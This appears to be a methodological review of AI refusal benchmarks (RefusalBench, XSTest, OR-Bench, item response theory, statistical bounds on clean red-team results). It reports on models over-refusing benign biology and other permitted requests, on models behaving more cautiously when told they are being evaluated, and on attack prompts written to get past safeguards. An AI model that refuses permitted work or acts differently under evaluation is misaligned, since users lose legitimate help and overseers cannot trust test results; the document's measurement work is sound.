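| GPT-5.5 | 57.9 | 51.9 | 87.7 | 65.8 | 100 | 0.298 |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0 | 54.0 | 81.7 | 46.3 | 100 | 0.787 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 4.3 | 15.7 | 42.1 | 20.7 | 10.7 | 0.379 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.8 | 2.6 | 17.0 | 7.8 | 96.0 | 0.132 |
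| Nemotron 3 Super | 0.4 | 0.9 | 6.8 | 2.7 | 89.3 | 0.064 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 1.3 | 0.004 |

Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek V3.2 each refused the control prompts only once in 75 tries, so their willingness to help with the research requests is not evidence of good judgement about research. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Nemotron also refused few research requests, but they refused most of the control prompts. Judged on the research requests alone, Nemotron would have looked almost as permissive as Llama.

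Oddly, GPT-5.4 Mini refused more of the dual-use research requests than of the controls. This may be partly because three judge models graded the research requests, while a search for refusal phrases scored the controls. In a check against the judges, the phrase search made four errors in 150 replies, all of them missed hedged refusals. GPT-5.4 Mini deflected 15% of the dual-use requests without declining outright, so the search may have missed some of its refusals among the controls.

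Refusal rates also leave out hedging, which is partial help with caveats or omissions. Gemini 3.1 Pro hedged in 64% of its replies to dual-use requests and helped fully in 16%. If hedging counts as caution, Gemini was about as cautious on these requests as Grok, which refused 82% and rarely hedged. DeepSeek R1 refused none of the requests but hedged on 36%.

Nine of the 18 models that Weidener and colleagues class as frontier refused fewer than half of the dual-use requests and gave partial help with at least a tenth. Only about a third of these partial answers cited safety policy, biosecurity or possible misuse. The researchers didn't assess how useful the answers would be to someone with bad intentions. An answer could count as partial help whether it gave a full protocol with a disclaimer or redirected the user to harmless information.

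RefusalBench measures default caution only approximately, because every request came with a short system prompt telling the model to be a helpful biology assistant and answer as completely as possible. A follow-up test ran 36 of the requests on five models without a system prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 refused 94% of them without the prompt and 97% with it, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 81% both times. DeepSeek R1 refused 15% without it and none with it, although the two conditions had partly different judges.

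### Why the best discriminator ranks seventh

Refusing a benign request raises a model's overall refusal rate but lowers its *J*. Kimi K2.6 refused nearly every request, so it had the highest overall refusal rate and a *J* close to zero.

Grok 4.20 ranked first on *J*, but six models refused more often overall, and all six also refused more of the dual-use requests. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which came second with a *J* of 0.677, refused every dual-use request, 18 percentage points more than Grok, but it also refused 32% of the benign requests, 29 points more.

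Weidener and colleagues also calculated *J* with the control prompts instead of the dual-use requests. Grok still ranked first (0.970), and Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from eighth to second (0.922). The four Claude models kept the same scores because they refused every prompt in both sets.

### Refusals that may come from outside the model

After adjusting for the task and the level of risk, Weidener and colleagues estimate that the odds of refusal were 21 times as high for Anthropic's models as for the others. The 95% interval is 5.7 to 78 after allowing for the similarity of replies from the same model. They attribute the difference to the "access path", meaning everything between a user's request and the reply, including any filters the company runs before or after the model.

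One reason is that all of the Anthropic refusals on the control prompts were marked as blocked by a content filter. Another is that 99.8% of the Anthropic refusals on the main prompts shared the reason code "safety policy". This second reason is weaker than it looks, because the scoring rules gave that code automatically to replies blocked by certain filters, without asking the judges. The uniform code may therefore reflect the scoring rule as much as any standard refusal templates.

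The follow-up test with other system prompts provides better evidence. Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 refused every borderline and dual-use request under all four alternative prompts. One prompt vouched for the user as a qualified researcher doing approved work. It could have lowered the refusal rate by any amount, so the lack of any change is informative. Another prompt told the model to refuse when in doubt, but the results on these requests can't show whether it increases caution, because the refusal rate was already 100%.

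The system prompt did seem to matter a little on benign requests. Sonnet refused 42% of them without a system prompt and 62% when the system prompt vouched for the user. These figures come from only 12 requests with five tries each, and their 95% intervals overlap, although the paper describes them as separate. If the difference is real, either the filter also reads the system prompt or the model makes some of the decisions itself.

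Refusals also depended on the task. Anthropic's models refused 10% of benign requests about predicting a protein's structure and 84% of those about designing an enzyme. They refused 35% of borderline requests for bioinformatics scripts and all other borderline requests. Weidener and colleagues think refusals may depend on how directly someone could use the answer to cause harm, but they haven't ruled out a keyword filter.

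These results don't distinguish refusals by the model from refusals by the service around it, which look the same to a user. The researchers say that separating the two would require other tests.

Amazon Nova Pro responded very differently to the same system prompts. It refused no requests under three of the alternatives, but 86.7% when told to refuse if in doubt, so its low default refusal rate was not due to an inability to refuse. It still showed poor judgement under that instruction. Benign requests made up a third of the test, so it must have refused at least 60% of them, even if it refused all the others.

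### Whether over-refusal has fallen

XSTest, one of the two best-known tests of over-refusal, dates from 2023. Röttger and colleagues found that Llama 2 with its original system prompt fully refused 24 of 25 questions that placed violence or crime in a safe setting, such as a video game. Removing the system prompt cut full refusals across all the safe prompts from 38% to 14%. Meta later dropped that system prompt in response to this and other criticism. GPT-4 refused few safe prompts overall, but it fully refused about half of the privacy questions about fictional characters, such as one about James Bond's social security number.

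XSTest soon had little room left to show improvement. In 2023, GPT-4 already refused all but one of the test's unsafe prompts. Llama 3 70B could answer nearly all of the safe prompts by the time Cui and colleagues wrote about OR-Bench, and they called XSTest too simple for the newest models. They also report that developers of models such as Llama 3 had replaced XSTest with private test sets, so outsiders can't check the results.

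Cui and colleagues designed OR-Bench to be harder. They had one language model write toxic requests and rewrite them as safe ones that still looked toxic. Three other models then voted on whether each rewritten request was safe. This produced 80,000 prompts, including a hard set of about 1,000. The table shows the percentage of the hard set that earlier and later versions of four models refused.

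| Model | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 57.4 (March 2023) | 12.7 (January 2024) |
| Claude Sonnet | 94.4 (version 3) | 43.8 (version 3.5) |
| Llama 70B | 96.0 (version 2) | 3.0 (version 3.1) |
| Gemini Pro | 9.7 (version 1.0) | 88.0 (version 1.5) |

Over-refusal fell steeply in three of these four cases. GPT-3.5 Turbo also became less safe, and its last version refused only 62% of the toxic prompts. Gemini, by contrast, became both safer and more prone to needless refusals.

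The hard set probably exaggerates some of the falls in refusal rates. It contains safe prompts that at least three of the largest or newest models had refused, so models whose refusals helped to choose the prompts are at a disadvantage compared with later models. Cui and colleagues say the full set better reflects normal use. On the full set, the first GPT-3.5 Turbo refused 49% of prompts and Claude 2.1 refused 73%.

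The hard set can also make a large improvement look small when refusal rates are near the ceiling. Anthropic claimed a lower over-refusal rate in its own report on Claude 3, which Cui and colleagues contrast with the high rates they measured. Both findings can be true, because Claude 2.1 refused 99.8% of the hard set and Claude 3 Opus refused 91.0%. That fall is only 9 percentage points, but it cut the odds of refusal to about a fiftieth. For Llama 3, the developer's own figures agreed closely with OR-Bench.

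Cui and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.89 between refusing toxic prompts and refusing safe ones. The link persisted in 2026, with a rank correlation of 0.88 between the benign and dual-use refusal rates of the 19 models in RefusalBench.

A single instruction can make a model refuse more toxic prompts and more safe ones. When Cui and colleagues told GPT-3.5 Turbo to be helpful and safe, its refusal rate rose by about 35 percentage points on toxic prompts and 55 on safe ones. The trade-off varies between models. With the same instruction, Mistral Large's refusal rate rose by about 20 points on toxic prompts and only 10 on safe ones. In RefusalBench, Grok 4.20 refused nearly as many dual-use requests as GPT-5.5 but far fewer benign ones.

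*Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?* (Mittal, 2026) audits four models and gives more recent scores on both tests. The refusal rates look alarmingly high.

| Model | XSTest | OR-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 41% | 48% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 38% | 87% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 36% | 30% |
| o4-mini | 76% | 100% |

These figures can't be compared with the older ones. Mittal's XSTest rate combines safe and unsafe prompts. If the test used all 450, a model that refused only the 200 unsafe ones would score 44%, so GPT-4.1's 41% may include hardly any over-refusal. The OR-Bench rate may also include unsafe prompts. Mittal describes the hard set as having 1,319 prompts in one place and 1,974 in another, and the extra 655 may be the separate toxic set, which has about 600.

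Mittal also accessed all four models through Microsoft's Azure service and counted blocks by Azure's content filter as refusals, so the 100% for o4-mini may be due more to the filter than to the model.

Other recent results are mixed. In the blank-image experiment described earlier, Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 12% of 100 borderline OR-Bench prompts without the image. That is low compared with earlier Claude models, although the prompts were a different selection. In RefusalBench, 13 of the 19 models refused 6% or fewer of the benign requests, and the other six refused 32% or more. Over-refusal fell in several model families up to 2024 but remains common in some current models, at least for biology.

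### How much the default changes between releases

Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 behaved almost identically in RefusalBench. Their outcomes differed in six of 703 matched attempts, three in each direction. Opus 4.7 refused in 112 attempts where 4.6 had not, and the reverse happened once. If a request counts as refused when the model refused in most of its five attempts, Opus 4.7 refused 23 requests that 4.6 had not, 21 of them benign, and still refused every request that 4.6 had.

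Weidener and colleagues call this a step backwards in calibration, because *J* fell from 0.667 to 0.234 with no gain on dangerous requests. That is a fair description for a researcher who works with human proteins. But the earlier versions already refused every dual-use request and every control prompt, so RefusalBench could not have shown a gain. Opus 4.7 might, for example, have been better at refusing disguised requests, and the results would not have reflected it.

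Models have also come to refuse less often by default. Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026), in *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, sent the same 726 prompts to two generations of four model families. Professional testers had written the prompts, half of which included images, to get past the models' safeguards. Human raters scored each reply for harm and flagged outright refusals.

GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused outright much less often than GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.5. Pixtral Large refused slightly less often than Pixtral 12B, while Qwen Omni refused more often than Qwen VL Plus. The table gives harmful compliance, defined here as the share of attacks that produced any harmful content.

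| Family | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | 19% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet | 9% | 19% |
| Pixtral | 62% | 55% |
| Qwen | 39% | 34% |

Harmful compliance rose as refusals fell in both the GPT and Claude families. The prompts were attacks, so the fall in refusals isn't evidence that GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 over-refuses less. Pixtral had slightly fewer refusals and less harm, so some of its replies must have become safer without becoming refusals.

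The size of these changes is uncertain because the paper's main text and appendix give different figures. Harmful compliance is 4 to 7% for GPT-4o and under 3% for Claude Sonnet 3.5 in the main text, but 19% and 9% in the appendix. By the main text's figures, GPT and Claude got worse by even more, and Qwen's small improvement disappears because the older model is also at about 34%.

All four rates in the table also moved towards their average, which was about a third in both rounds. Less accurate rating in the second round could cause this, because random errors make models look more alike. Seventeen people rated the first round and 12 the second. Having the second group rate a sample of the first-round replies would show whether the models or the ratings had changed.

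A researcher who tests a warning on a new release needs to measure the model's baseline caution again, because a ceiling effect may appear or disappear between versions.

### The rules that models state for themselves

Asking a model about its policy does not replace measuring its default behaviour. Mittal asked the four models in the audit to describe their policy on each of 45 categories of harmful request. A judge model then sorted the descriptions into absolute rules, which allow no exceptions; conditional rules, which allow help in specified circumstances; and adaptive rules, which also depend on how the user frames the request. Mittal set aside descriptions too vague to test, including 13 of o4-mini's 45.

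Each rule predicts whether the model will refuse a given prompt. Mittal then sent the prompts in new conversations and calculated

consistency = prompts where the prediction was right / prompts where the rule made a prediction.

GPT-4.1's stated rule, for example, was to always refuse requests about threats and intimidation. Following it would have produced 207 refusals, but the model refused 72 times, a consistency of 0.35.

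All four models stated an absolute rule against advice on poisoning or harming animals. Consistency with this rule was 0.72 for o4-mini, 0.31 for GPT-4.1, 0.27 for DeepSeek-V3.1 and 0.21 for Llama-3.3-70B. One of the prompts was about persuading people to feed their pets lilies, which are poisonous to cats.

For an absolute rule, this score is the refusal rate on harmful prompts. Models that stated the same rule therefore behaved very differently, but the scores don't show that the stated rule influenced o4-mini more than Llama. The difference may arise because o4-mini simply refuses more, or because the Azure filter blocked more of its requests. Conditional and adaptive rules also predicted refusal on the SORRY-Bench prompts, because Mittal assumed that none of those prompts met the stated exceptions. All the recorded violations occurred on these prompts, so the score barely depends on which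 rule the model stated.

How cautious a model appears depends a lot on the prompts. Mittal used 450 original requests and 9,000 rewritten versions, and GPT-4.1 refused 67% of the originals but only 23% of the rewrites. The published counts suggest that Mittal tested adaptive rules on only the ten originals in each category, but tested absolute rules on the rewrites as well. GPT-4.1 stated adaptive rules in 32 categories, which probably helped it score 0.545 overall, compared with 0.294 for DeepSeek. On absolute rules alone, GPT-4.1 scored 0.324 and DeepSeek scored 0.264.

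The scoring may also exaggerate the fall in refusals on rewritten prompts. Mittal counted a substantial reply as compliance if it contained none of 48 refusal phrases. A nonsensical answer to a request in Morse code could therefore count as compliance, whereas SORRY-Bench's own scoring counts it as a refusal.

When a model's behaviour contradicts its stated policy, sometimes the policy is the mistake. DeepSeek's stated policy was to refuse all requests involving religious proselytising, but it wrote a Facebook post promoting Hinduism when asked. The policy was far more cautious than the model's behaviour, and probably too cautious, since most people would see nothing wrong with the post.

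A better test of the models' self-stated rules would use the exceptions in those rules. Llama's stated rule allowed help with copyrighted material if the user had clear evidence of permission. An experimenter could ask for the same song lyrics with and without that evidence. If Llama follows its rule, it should refuse only when the evidence is missing.

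## Studies of the tests themselves and ways to restore their power to distinguish

Many tests of refusal can no longer separate current models. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, examined results for 81 models on four sets of harmful prompts in HELM Safety, a public leaderboard hosted at Stanford. On three of the sets, the average model passed between 92% and 94% of the prompts, so a warning could barely raise most models' scores. Only HarmBench, with an average of 67%, still showed large differences between models.

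### Four models that looked alike

In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, the study behind the harm gap, Zhang and colleagues sent four open models 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on the same themes, in plain text and in an altered written form. The table gives the percentage of requests each model refused.

| Model | Harmful, plain | Harmless, plain | Harmful, altered | Harmless, altered |
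|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 92 | 10 | 99 | 99 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92 | 11 | 91 | 30 |
| Tülu-3-8B | 95 | 16 | 93 | 48 |
| Mistral-7B | 38 | 1 | 91 | 63 |
| Highest minus lowest | 57 | 15 | 8 | 69 |

Altering the text reduced the spread between models from 57 to 8 percentage points on harmful requests, but increased it from 15 to 69 percentage points on harmless ones.

The spread on harmful requests shrank only because of Mistral. The other three models were already within 3 points of each other in plain text, and their spread grew to 8. The result for harmless requests is more robust, because the spread still grows from 6 points to 69 without Mistral.

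To see how large a spread chance alone would produce, the researchers simulated four identical models. Each simulated model refused an altered prompt with a probability equal to the share of the four real models that had refused it. If three of the four had refused, for example, the probability was 75%. The researchers then recorded the difference between the highest and lowest refusal rates over all 100 prompts, and repeated the simulation 20,000 times.

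On altered harmful requests, the simulated models typically differed by 4 points, and by more than 7 in only 5% of the simulations. The observed difference of 8 points is slightly more than chance would explain (*p* = 0.03). In an earlier version of the simulation, the researchers gave every prompt the same probability of refusal, which produced a typical difference of 5 points (*p* = 0.12). That version overstates chance variation, because a prompt that every model always refuses can't make identical models differ. Either way, 8 points is too little to rank four models on 100 prompts.

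The altered requests also came with a fixed introductory text. When the researchers put this text around unaltered requests, Llama's refusals rose from 93% to 99% on harmful requests and from 10% to 83% on harmless ones. Qwen's refusals barely changed. An experimenter who had tested Llama only on harmful requests would have thought the text had very little effect.

Zhang and colleagues then followed Tülu through three stages of training: example replies, DPO, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Between the end of the first stage and the end of the third, its refusals of altered harmful requests fell from 99% to 94%. Five prompts changed, all in the same direction (exact McNemar test, *p* = 0.06). Refusals of altered harmless requests fell from 79% to 48%, so the harm gap rose from 0.20 to 0.46, an increase of 0.26 (95% interval, 0.14 to 0.38).

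The researchers say the harmful-side score cannot detect this improvement, which is slightly too strong. The less strict mid-*p* test gives a p-value of 0.03 for the same five prompts. After the second stage, the model refused 90 of the harmful requests, and a fall from 99 to 90 is significant in the exact test however the responses to individual prompts changed. But someone who saw only the harmful side would conclude that training had made the model a little less safe, when its main effect was that the model refused 31 fewer of the 100 harmless requests.

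Zhang and colleagues say they can't tell why the models' scores on altered harmful requests are so close. The models may refuse any text in this form, whether the request is harmful or harmless. Or their refusal rates may be so near 100% that real differences can't show. The first explanation can't fully account for Qwen's results, because Qwen refused far fewer of the harmless requests than of the harmful ones. Llama refused 99% of both, so either explanation fits.

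In a second altered form, Llama refused 59% of harmful requests and 41% of harmless ones, so it doesn't always treat the two equally when the text looks strange. The harmful requests also separated the models much better, with refusal rates from 44% to 86% among the three that could read them. Mistral couldn't read this form and refused everything.

### Prompts that nearly every model passes

Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, analysed the replies of 192 models to eight safety benchmarks. Two of the four researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI systems. Their item response model gives each language model an ability θ, and each prompt a difficulty *b* and a discrimination *a*:

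P(pass) = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*a*(θ − *b*))).

A model passes a prompt when it gives the response that the benchmark rewards, such as refusing a harmful request or answering a harmless one. A model whose ability equals the prompt's difficulty passes half the time, and higher discrimination makes the probability of passing rise more steeply with ability around that point.

As in simpler item response models, a prompt is most informative when the chance of passing is near 50%. Here its information also grows with the square of its discrimination, so a prompt that a model passes 99% of the time can be as informative as one it passes half the time if the first has about five times the discrimination. Discrimination varied roughly tenfold within each benchmark, so the pass rate alone doesn't determine how useful a prompt is.

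The researchers removed prompts that had the same outcome for every model, because these give no information about how the models differ. Removing these and the unanswered prompts cut the total from 5,255 to 5,067. The researchers kept prompts that nearly every model passes, but these are hard to calibrate because the estimate of a prompt's difficulty may depend on as few as one or two failures.

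The estimates of discrimination were also unstable. The researchers split the models into two halves and picked the 25 prompts with the highest discrimination in the first half. In the second half, these prompts kept only 28% of their discrimination on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, and 38% on HarmBench. Adding assumptions that pull extreme estimates towards moderate values raised the figures to 68% and 76%. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, also caution that AI benchmark data often differs from human testing data, which typically comes from thousands of test-takers.

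Very cautious models cause the same problem as very easy prompts. If a model passes every prompt, an estimate of its ability based only on its replies would be infinite. The method gives a finite estimate only because it assumes that abilities follow a normal distribution. Item response theory can't recover differences between models if the prompts didn't elicit them.

Adaptive tests can reduce the number of replies needed by picking each prompt to be as informative as possible given the model's earlier replies. On HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench's hard set, about ten adaptively chosen prompts estimated the full score with 18 to 34% less error than ten random ones, and ranked the models almost as the full benchmark did (correlations of 0.92 to 0.94). The advantage shrinks as tests get longer. With 50 prompts, random selection did as well or better on five of the eight benchmarks. Because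 the ten prompts only estimate the full benchmark's score, they can't distinguish models that the full benchmark can't.

Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, also found that adaptive testing works on safety benchmarks. They estimate that full suites would need about 100,000 replies, most of which would do little to help rank the models.

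Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that three factors, which they named refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, explained 77% of the variance in the models' abilities across benchmarks, compared with 47% for a single factor. The evidence for at least two factors is strong, but the third is less certain. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench were at one end of the refusal strictness factor and OR-Bench's hard set was at the other, so models that did well at refusing harmful requests tended to do badly at answering harmless ones.

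The researchers recommend reversing the OR-Bench score before averaging it with the other two. With this change, the model ranking from 25 adaptively chosen prompts had a correlation of 0.96 with the full result, up from 0.79. But the reversed average measures how readily a model refuses, so a model that refuses everything gets the top score. Without the reversal, the average resembles the harm gap, and its lower correlation suggests that judgement about harm takes more prompts to measure than readiness to refuse.

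To imitate a model that behaves differently under evaluation, the researchers also told models that they were being evaluated and should act with maximum caution. When this instruction was added to every HarmBench prompt, estimated ability rose by a median of 1.69. For a prompt with a discrimination of 1, an increase of that size raises a 50% refusal rate to 84%.

### How common saturation is

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when the best models' scores are near the highest level reached so far and too close together to tell apart. They studied 60 text benchmarks, mostly of abilities such as knowledge, reasoning and coding, so their results apply to safety tests only by analogy.

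Their index compares the best score *s*₁ with the fifth-best *s*₅, where *n* is the number of test items:

SE = √[(*s*₁(1 − *s*₁) + *s*₅(1 − *s*₅))/√*n*]

index = exp(−((*s*₁ − *s*₅)/SE)²).

The index is close to 1 when the difference between the two scores is small compared with its estimated error (SE). Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, which counts as high or very high saturation.

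That count depends heavily on how the standard error is calculated. The usual formula divides by *n*, but Akhtar and colleagues divide by √*n* so that a few very large benchmarks don't dominate. If the best model scores 98% and the fifth-best 95% on 400 items, their formula gives an index of 0.76, which counts as high saturation, while dividing by *n* gives 0.005, which counts as very low. When they divided by *n* on their own data, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same one of five saturation categories. The order of the benchmarks changed much less (a rank correlation of 0.92), so the study is better evidence about which benchmarks are more saturated than about how many are saturated.

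Several supposed safeguards against saturation made no clear difference. Benchmarks with private test items were about as saturated as public ones, although only four benchmarks had private items. Open-ended questions did no better than multiple choice. Multilingual benchmarks were less saturated than English ones, but they were also 16 months younger on average, which explains most of the difference. Varying the wording of items instead of filling in templates didn't clearly help.

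Saturation was high in 43% of benchmarks under two years old and 55% of those over five, but this trend with age was not statistically significant. Larger benchmarks were less saturated, partly because a larger *n* lowers the index for the same scores. Benchmarks written by experts were also less saturated than others of similar age.

### Choosing prompts that can show a change

An experimenter can restore headroom by using requests that the model refuses about half the time. The second measurement in the blank-image experiment did this to a lesser degree. Finding such requests takes a pilot that collects several replies to each one, and a set chosen for one model may be useless for another model or for the next release. The warning's effect on these requests is also larger than it would be in ordinary use.

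Models' scores on a set of prompts can differ for reasons other than caution. Of the 398 HarmBench prompts that Stewart and colleagues analysed, 100 ask for copyrighted text. Whether a model reproduces a song depends largely on whether it memorised the song in training, and results on these prompts correlated only moderately with results on the others. Some of the spread that HarmBench still shows therefore comes from differences in what models memorised.

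Adding matched harmless prompts shows whether a warning improves a model's judgement or just makes it refuse more. It also doubles the number of replies, and someone has to decide which requests are harmless. The harm gap, which is the refusal rate on harmful prompts minus the rate on harmless ones, combines the random errors of both rates. With 100 prompts of each kind and refusal rates of 90% and 50%, the standard errors of the two rates are 3 and 5 percentage points, and the standard error of the gap is 5.8 points.

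A few prompts that every model should refuse, like the controls in RefusalBench, are enough to identify models that refuse almost nothing. For a careful model that already refuses them all, these prompts can only show whether added context makes it refuse less often.

### Getting more from the replies

Graded harm scores can capture changes that a yes-or-no count misses, for example when a warning turns a detailed harmful answer into a vague one. HELM Safety grades replies on five levels, but Stewart and colleagues counted a reply as a pass only if both judge models gave it the top grade. They kept to two outcomes partly because using grades would have meant estimating more quantities for each prompt from the same 81 models. Grades also help little at the ceiling, because between 92% and 94% of replies on the three saturated sets already had the top grade from both judges.

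Estimating the probability of refusal from repeated replies can help more. If a warning raises that probability from 90% to 99% for a request, comparing one reply with the warning to one without it will show a new refusal only about one time in ten. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) collected ten replies per prompt from 61 model configurations. The strongest common pattern in the results explained 24% of the variance with one reply per prompt and 73% with ten, because much of the random variation had averaged out. This took 1.9 million replies, and repetition can't replace a wide range of prompts, since ten replies to one request don't show how the warning affects another.

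Paraphrasing a request tests whether a refusal depends on its wording. Suppose two models each refuse 10% of harmless requests. The first refuses every paraphrase of one request in ten, and the second refuses one paraphrase in ten of every request. A mild warning would probably change more of the second model's replies, because small changes in wording already affect them.

Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025), in *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, built ParaGuard, a set of about 10,000 harmless prompts, by writing five paraphrases for each of 2,000 originals. For each refused prompt, they found the five most similar prompts that the model had answered. They scored how differently the model processed the refused and answered prompts, and called a refusal confused if the score was at least 0.75. Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 8B both refused 4.7% of the prompts, but 41% of Mistral's refusals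 were confused, compared with 0.4% of Qwen's.

That hundredfold difference comes largely from the cut-off. The average scores were 0.74 for Mistral and 0.67 for Qwen, so Mistral's refusals were clustered around the 0.75 cut-off and Qwen's mostly fell just short of it. The score also rises when the model processes two prompts more differently, which isn't the same as inconsistency. A simpler measure would be the share of paraphrase groups in which the model refuses some versions and answers others. Paraphrases take work to write and check. An experimenter should also resample whole groups when calculating uncertainty, because versions of one request aren't independent.

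Reporting the baseline beside every change costs almost nothing, and readers need it to judge how much a 2-point fall in harmful compliance matters.

### An example design

Suppose an experimenter wants to know whether a one-sentence warning makes a model refuse more often. The figures here are invented.

In the pilot, which omits the warning, the model replies five times to each of 500 harmful requests. It refuses 400 of them every time and the other 100 only some of the time. The experimenter keeps those 100, writes a harmless request on the same theme for each, and randomly selects 100 of the other 400 as controls.

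The pilot replies can't serve as the baseline, because chance affected which requests the experimenter kept. A request that the model refuses 90% of the time has a 41% chance of getting at least one reply other than a refusal in five tries, so some of the 100 requests are closer to the ceiling than they appeared in the pilot.

The main experiment therefore collects two new replies to each of the 300 prompts, one with the warning added to the prompt and one with a neutral sentence of the same length. Beforehand, the experimenter chooses the main outcome, which is whether the model refuses the requests it had refused inconsistently. Afterwards, someone who doesn't know which replies were given with the warning checks every pair in which the outcome changed. The pilot takes 2,500 replies and the main experiment 600.

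| Requests (100 of each) | Refused without warning | Refused with warning | Changed to refusal | Changed from refusal | Exact *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, sometimes refused in the pilot | 54 | 73 | 30 | 11 | 0.004 |
| Harmful, always refused in the pilot | 99 | 100 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Harmless, matched to the first row | 12 | 22 | 13 | 3 | 0.02 |

The model refused 11 requests only when the warning was absent. This doesn't show that the warning backfired, because the model responds to these requests inconsistently anyway.

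The harm gap on the matched requests rises from 0.42 to 0.51, but the 95% interval for the change runs from −0.05 to 0.23. The warning has made the model more cautious, but the result doesn't establish whether it has also improved the model's judgement. The experimenter would need about 500 matched pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise of 0.09 in the gap.

The experimenter found 400 controls and 100 inconsistently refused requests in the pilot, and so gives the controls four times the weight when estimating the effect on the original 500 requests. The overall refusal rate rises from 90.0% to 94.6%, so the warning removes nearly half of the non-refusals. If the experimenter had tested 100 of the 500 requests at random, about seven responses would have changed to refusals and two refusals would have changed to non-refusals, giving a *p*-value of 0.18.

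The experimenter could report the result like this: "The warning raised refusals from 54% to 73% on harmful requests that the model refuses inconsistently (95% interval for the change, 7 to 31 points). Refusals of matched harmless requests rose from 12% to 22%, so the gap between the two rates grew by 9 points (−5 to 23). The model already refused 99% of the more blatant requests, which left almost no room to measure a benefit."

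## What a near-perfect safety score does and does not establish

A model that gives no harmful replies to 520 harmful requests could still fail on as many as one in 174 similar requests. A perfect score is therefore strong evidence against common failures but weak evidence against rare ones, and it applies only to requests like those in the test.

### From no failures to an upper bound

Suppose a model's true harmful compliance rate is *p* and the prompts are independent. The chance that none of *n* prompts produces a harmful reply is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

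(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and log(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small, so the bound is about 3/*n*. Hanley and Lippman-Hand explained this "rule of three" to doctors in 1983, in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* With 520 prompts, the exact bound is 0.57%, which would allow about 5,700 failures per million similar requests.

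*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had died or lost a limb because of an injured blood vessel. The upper bounds on the risk still ranged from 4 in 1,000 to 12 in 100, and the highest corresponds to a series of about 25 patients.

The bound is a worst case and shouldn't be used as an estimate. In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (2002), Winkler, Smith and Fryback discuss a new contrast agent (a substance that makes tissue show up on scans) that caused no serious reactions in 167 patients. The rule of three bounds the risk at 1.8%. But the old agent caused reactions in 0.15% of patients, and someone who expected the new one to be similar would now estimate its risk at 0.02%, with a 95% chance that it is below 0.11%.

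These lower figures depend heavily on the starting assumption. Even using only standard ways of representing ignorance, Winkler and colleagues found upper limits from nearly zero to 1.8% for the same 167 patients. A developer who believes a model fails far less than 0.57% of the time may well be right, but 520 clean replies are not enough to establish it.

### The evidential ceiling

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026), from APIsec Research Labs, a security company's research unit, calculates how much a test result should change someone's mind. The "evidential ceiling" of a test is the largest factor by which one result can change the odds between two hypotheses, such as a harmful compliance rate of 0.1% and one of 0.05%. A test with a fixed number of prompts provides the most evidence of safety when the model never fails.

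The calculation starts with the chance of a clean result at each true rate.

| True harmful compliance rate | Chance of no failures in 520 prompts |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% |
| 0.5% | 7.4% |
| 0.1% | 59% |
| 0.05% | 77% |

The likelihood ratio is the chance of the result under one hypothesis divided by its chance under the other, and a ratio of 1 means no evidence either way. For failure rates of 0.1% against 0.05%, it is 0.59/0.77, or about 0.77. Someone who initially thought the two rates equally likely would lower the probability of the higher one from 50% to about 44%. Comparing 0.1% with a failure rate of zero gives a ratio of 0.59, so the evidence isn't weak just because the first two rates were similar.

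For 1% against 0.5%, the ratio is 0.07, and the probability of the higher rate falls from 50% to about 7%. The clean result is therefore strong evidence against a rate of 1%, even though it hardly separates the two low rates. Kaur uses this to argue against critics who consider safety benchmarks almost worthless, and the argument is convincing for failures this common.

A single failure can also be more informative than a clean result when failures are rare. One failure in 520 favours a failure rate of 0.1% over 0.05% by 1.54 to 1, while no failures favours the lower rate by only 1.3 to 1. The same single failure also favours 0.5% over 1% by about seven to one, because a model with a 1% rate would fail about five times on average.

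More prompts help only up to a point. Shifting the odds between rates of 0.1% and 0.05% by a factor of ten would take about 4,600 clean prompts. Even 100,000 clean prompts would shift the odds between a rate and half that rate by less than a factor of two if the higher rate were below about 14 per million. For catastrophic harms this rare, Kaur recommends relying on other evidence.

One option is to use a better method of attack. Suppose a team of testers can get harmful replies from 90% of unsafe models but only 10% of safe ones. If the team fails against a new model, that single failure multiplies the odds that the model is safe by nine. The team can only learn these success rates by first trying the method on models already known to be safe or unsafe, and Kaur says that developers almost never report such rates.

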